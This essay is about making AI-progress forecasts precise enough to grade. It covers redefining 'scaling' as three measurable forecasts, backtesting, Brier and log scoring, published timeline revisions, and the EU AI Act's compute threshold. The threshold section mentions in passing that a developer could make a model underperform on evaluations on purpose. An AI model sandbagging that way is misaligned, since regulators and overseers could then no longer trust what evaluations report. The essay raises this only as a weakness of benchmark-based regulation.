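A forecaster who argued in late 2021 that AI hardware had plenty of room to grow reviewed the argument four years later. Some claims were easy to grade. The forecaster had said that funding could grow enormously, and it did. Transistor density had fallen below its trend, and the industry's roadmap had delayed an 8-nanometre half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. Other claims were hard to grade. For example, the forecaster had expected chips to get faster at AI work as transistors shrank, and they did get much faster. But this was partly because designers specialised them for neural networks, so nobody could tell how much the shrinking had contributed.

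A reader of the original essay had been more precise, giving a 65 percent chance that chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. Chipmakers then moved much of the work to shorter numbers, which take less energy to multiply. For numbers of a fixed length, efficiency had risen about 2.9-fold by the time of the review and was on course to rise roughly eightfold by 2028. By that measure the prediction would narrowly fail, but it would probably succeed if operations on shorter numbers count equally. The prediction included a quantity, a date and a probability, but it also needed to define "operation".

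Forecasting platforms write detailed rules, but many of the rules depend on someone else's measurements. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a chatbot that could pass as human in a typed conversation. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, and the median answer was July 2031. But according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the last contest had taken place in 2019. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025. Only five people had answered it, but the platform's question about the first "weakly general" AI system also requires a test equivalent to the silver medal.

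A company can also withdraw a measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was a 40 percent chance. OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question could not be resolved. The survey's organisers still list it among their results. This is good practice because, if companies tend to drop measures that have stalled, quietly deleting such questions would remove more failures than successes.

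### Three forecasts in place of one

"Scaling will continue through 2028" could mean that developers will keep buying more compute, that a particular kind of training will keep improving models, or that models will improve by any means. The table replaces that claim with three forecasts, all for 31 December 2028. The probabilities are only examples.

| Part | Pretraining | RL compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
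| Claim | Loss falls to 0.68 or lower | One model's RL takes at least 5 × 10^27 operations | Best score reaches 190 |
| Measure | Loss on the code OpenAI used in November 2026 | Operations spent on making scored attempts and learning from them | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on its August 2026 scale |
| Cases counted | OpenAI's models | Any released model | Any released model |
| Starting value | 0.76 | About 10^26 in mid-2025 | 161 in August 2026 |
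| Source | OpenAI | The developer, or else Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI |
| Probability | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Refuted if | The last published loss is above 0.68 | Neither source reports such a model | The best score is below 190 |
| Replacement accepted | None | A new kind of training, at the low end of its measured exchange rate | A later version of the index, if at least ten models have scores on both |

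Each threshold separates two plausible futures. OpenAI's loss would fall only to about 0.71 by the end of 2028 at its 2022–2025 rate, but would drop below 0.68 long before then at its 2026 rate. From 10^26 operations in mid-2025, RL compute would reach 5 × 10^27 in spring 2028 if it grows fourfold a year, or in autumn 2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the ECI's growth at 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 197. Reaching 190 requires 12 points a year.

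The RL forecast defines its measure by what the computers do, because a company could rename its RL stage or merge it with another. The pretraining forecast uses the last published value if OpenAI stops reporting, so it can still fail in that case. The forecaster should include the chance of this in the probability. Someone who sees an 85 percent chance of reaching 0.68 if OpenAI keeps publishing, and a one-in-six chance that it will stop first, should say about 70 percent.

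All three forecasts use calendar time as the input measure, so they test whether progress continues but not whether a scaling law holds. A developer that knows its own compute could add a fourth forecast, such as that ten times the pretraining compute, with the same recipe, will cut the loss above the floor by at least 25 percent. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a 34 percent reduction.

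### If developers change methods again

Suppose that in 2027 developers find a way for models to keep learning during use, and put most of their new compute into it. By the end of 2028, pretraining loss has stalled at 0.71. The largest RL run has used 10^27 operations, and its developer has used another 10^27 on the new kind of learning. The best ECI score is 195. Anyone who had predicted that "scaling will continue" could claim to have been right.

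The pretraining forecast has failed, and no replacement can change that. The RL forecast depends on the exchange rate. Suppose researchers train several models both ways and find that one operation of the new learning is worth between 3 and 30 operations of RL. The developer's total is then equivalent to 4 × 10^27 operations of RL at the low end, which falls short, and 3.1 × 10^28 at the high end, which passes easily. The forecast specified the low end, so it fails. A forecaster could reasonably have chosen the middle of the range, but only before knowing which choice would make the forecast pass.

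The output forecast has succeeded, so a buyer who only wanted to know how good models would be got the right answer. But a company that built data centres for ever larger pretraining runs can see that it planned for the wrong thing.

Forecasters should keep updating the old series after such a change. Anyone who stopped tracking pretraining loss during the pause of 2025 would have missed the loss falling rapidly in 2026.

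### Testing a method before the date arrives

Forecasters can test a method now by holding back the largest training runs. To test a forecast for 10^26 operations, someone with results from 10^20 to 10^24 can fit a formula to the runs up to 10^22 and check its prediction against the 10^24 results. The test and the real forecast both extrapolate a hundredfold, although a curve that is straight at small scale may still bend later. The public tests of RL laws on language models covered a factor of two or three, so they offer little support for a fiftyfold extrapolation like the one in the table.

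Backtesting, or hindcasting, applies the same idea to dates. A backtest that starts at the end of 2024 can't use later corrections, such as METR's revised time horizon for GPT-4. Even a few weeks can matter. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 that people had made before seeing it.

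A forecasting method should also beat a simple baseline. The easiest baseline is to assume no change. For the 2025 survey, this baseline is a percentage on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Latest score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
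| FrontierMath | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while assuming no change would have missed by 30. Most of that advantage came from OSWorld and Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts did only slightly better than assuming no change, missing by 7 points instead of 9. A simple time trend is a harder baseline to beat in a field that moves this fast. Epoch AI thinks many people underestimated Cybench scores partly because they didn't extrapolate existing trends.

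The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for less than a quarter of the miss. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third, scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she too had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

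### Scoring the result

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of making the progress it later made at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question, where lower is better, is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955. Specialists, who said 8.6 percent, score 0.835. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25.

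The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the same formula as a language model's loss on one token. The superforecasters score 3.77 and the specialists 2.45. The log score penalizes extreme confidence more than the Brier score does when it is wrong. If the superforecasters had said 0.1 percent, their Brier score would have risen only to 0.998, but their log score would have reached 6.9. The log score is therefore the better choice when the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters.

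Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.25 for saying 90 percent.

A fair score has to count all the forecasts. Across the Olympiad and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. But because all of these results occurred, someone who always answered 100 percent would have scored perfectly on them. That person would have done badly on climate technology, where participants in the same tournament overestimated progress. A fair score also needs many questions. It takes roughly 140 independent ones to tell with reasonable confidence whether events that a forecaster rates at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the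 time or only 60 percent.

### Revising a timeline in public

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's listed reasons included newly tested models, a faster estimated trend and METR's revised set of tasks, so readers could see that a change of measure had contributed to the new date.

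In August the group changed its main measure because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It also uses revenue and has kept the time-horizon version of the model on its website.

The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

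The weak point is the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, while 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict than a time horizon is, but much harder to measure. A forecast that uses it should specify whose estimate will be used to judge the forecast.

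Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave nearly the same date. The agreement offers some support, but the same person chose the parameters for each, and the group admits it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

The group also graded its *AI 2027* scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. It left some older predictions out of the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. There may be good reasons for this, but the estimate would be easier to trust alongside one that included them. The largest miss concerned public attention to AI. The group may well be right to wonder whether it picked a poor measure, since AI seems far more prominent than a year ago, but it still reported the miss.

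Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technology from politics, but a defender could then blame almost any regulation for a missed date. Forecasters could prevent this by listing in advance the events that would void the forecast.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model with 8 parameters, compared with the original's 33. Changing just one of those 33 can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so a simpler model is a useful check. But METR's date is for a different milestone, the automation of 99 percent of AI research and development, and the two models can be scored against each other only if they forecast the same event.

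### A compute threshold in law

Under the European Union's *AI Act*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million since August 2026.

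Compute suits this purpose in some ways, because a company can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it against the size of a data centre. A benchmark score exists only after training, and a developer can lower it by making the model underperform on purpose. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute the best proxy available before release, but they warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened.

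The legal definition is broad enough to cover RL. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. Estimates may be off by 30 percent, but that is only about ten weeks of growth when compute grows fourfold a year.

The exclusions matter more. Providers needn't count compute used for failed experiments, for reward models (which score attempts during RL), or for training a large model that they use to teach a smaller one. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a large model it never releases and 5 × 10^24 to train the smaller one, which would stay below the threshold. Every operation also counts equally under the guidelines, however many bits its numbers have, so a developer that switches to numbers with fewer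 bits may cross the threshold sooner on the same hardware.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, a forecast with a clear measure, date and range. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26. But the same forecast puts 45 to 148 models above 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fell below that level, so the higher threshold might already miss some very capable models.

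Using more compute at inference makes the problem worse. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. None of the compute-threshold regimes it surveys attaches any obligation to inference.

The AI Act allows for a change of measure. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the timing open. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities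 for February 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April, with tens of models about to pass 10^25, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

The difficulty is partly that the threshold has two possible purposes. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability should keep lowering it, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, but one with staff to examine only the leading models should keep raising it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would then rise automatically as training runs grew, but it would stall if developers moved their spending from training to inference, even while models kept improving. Regulators would depend less on any one measure if they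 used compute to decide which models to examine first, and evaluations to decide what their providers must do.

### Do fixed definitions miss real progress?

Someone could object that strict wording is unfair to forecasters who were right about what matters. A person who said in 2023 that ever larger pretraining runs would produce much better models by 2025 was right that models would get much better, but mostly wrong about the method. Recording this forecast as a failure seems pedantic, and forecasters who fear that outcome may prefer to stay vague.

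Forecasting the method and the result separately, as in the table, solves this. That person would then have one failed forecast and one successful one, and nobody would have to describe 2025 as a year without progress. The failed method forecast is also useful, because people spend billions of dollars on particular methods.

Existing measures will miss some progress. *Long list of AI questions* handles this by leaving many of its questions to a "resolution council", a group of people who would later judge the outcomes subjectively. A council can recognise an advance that no benchmark covers, but its members may change their minds about what counts as impressive, which would reintroduce metric drift. The council's verdict should therefore appear beside the fixed measure, and both should count in the forecaster's record.

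Forecasts about a panel's verdict are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute reworded it after criticism. The two differ because an expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it had.
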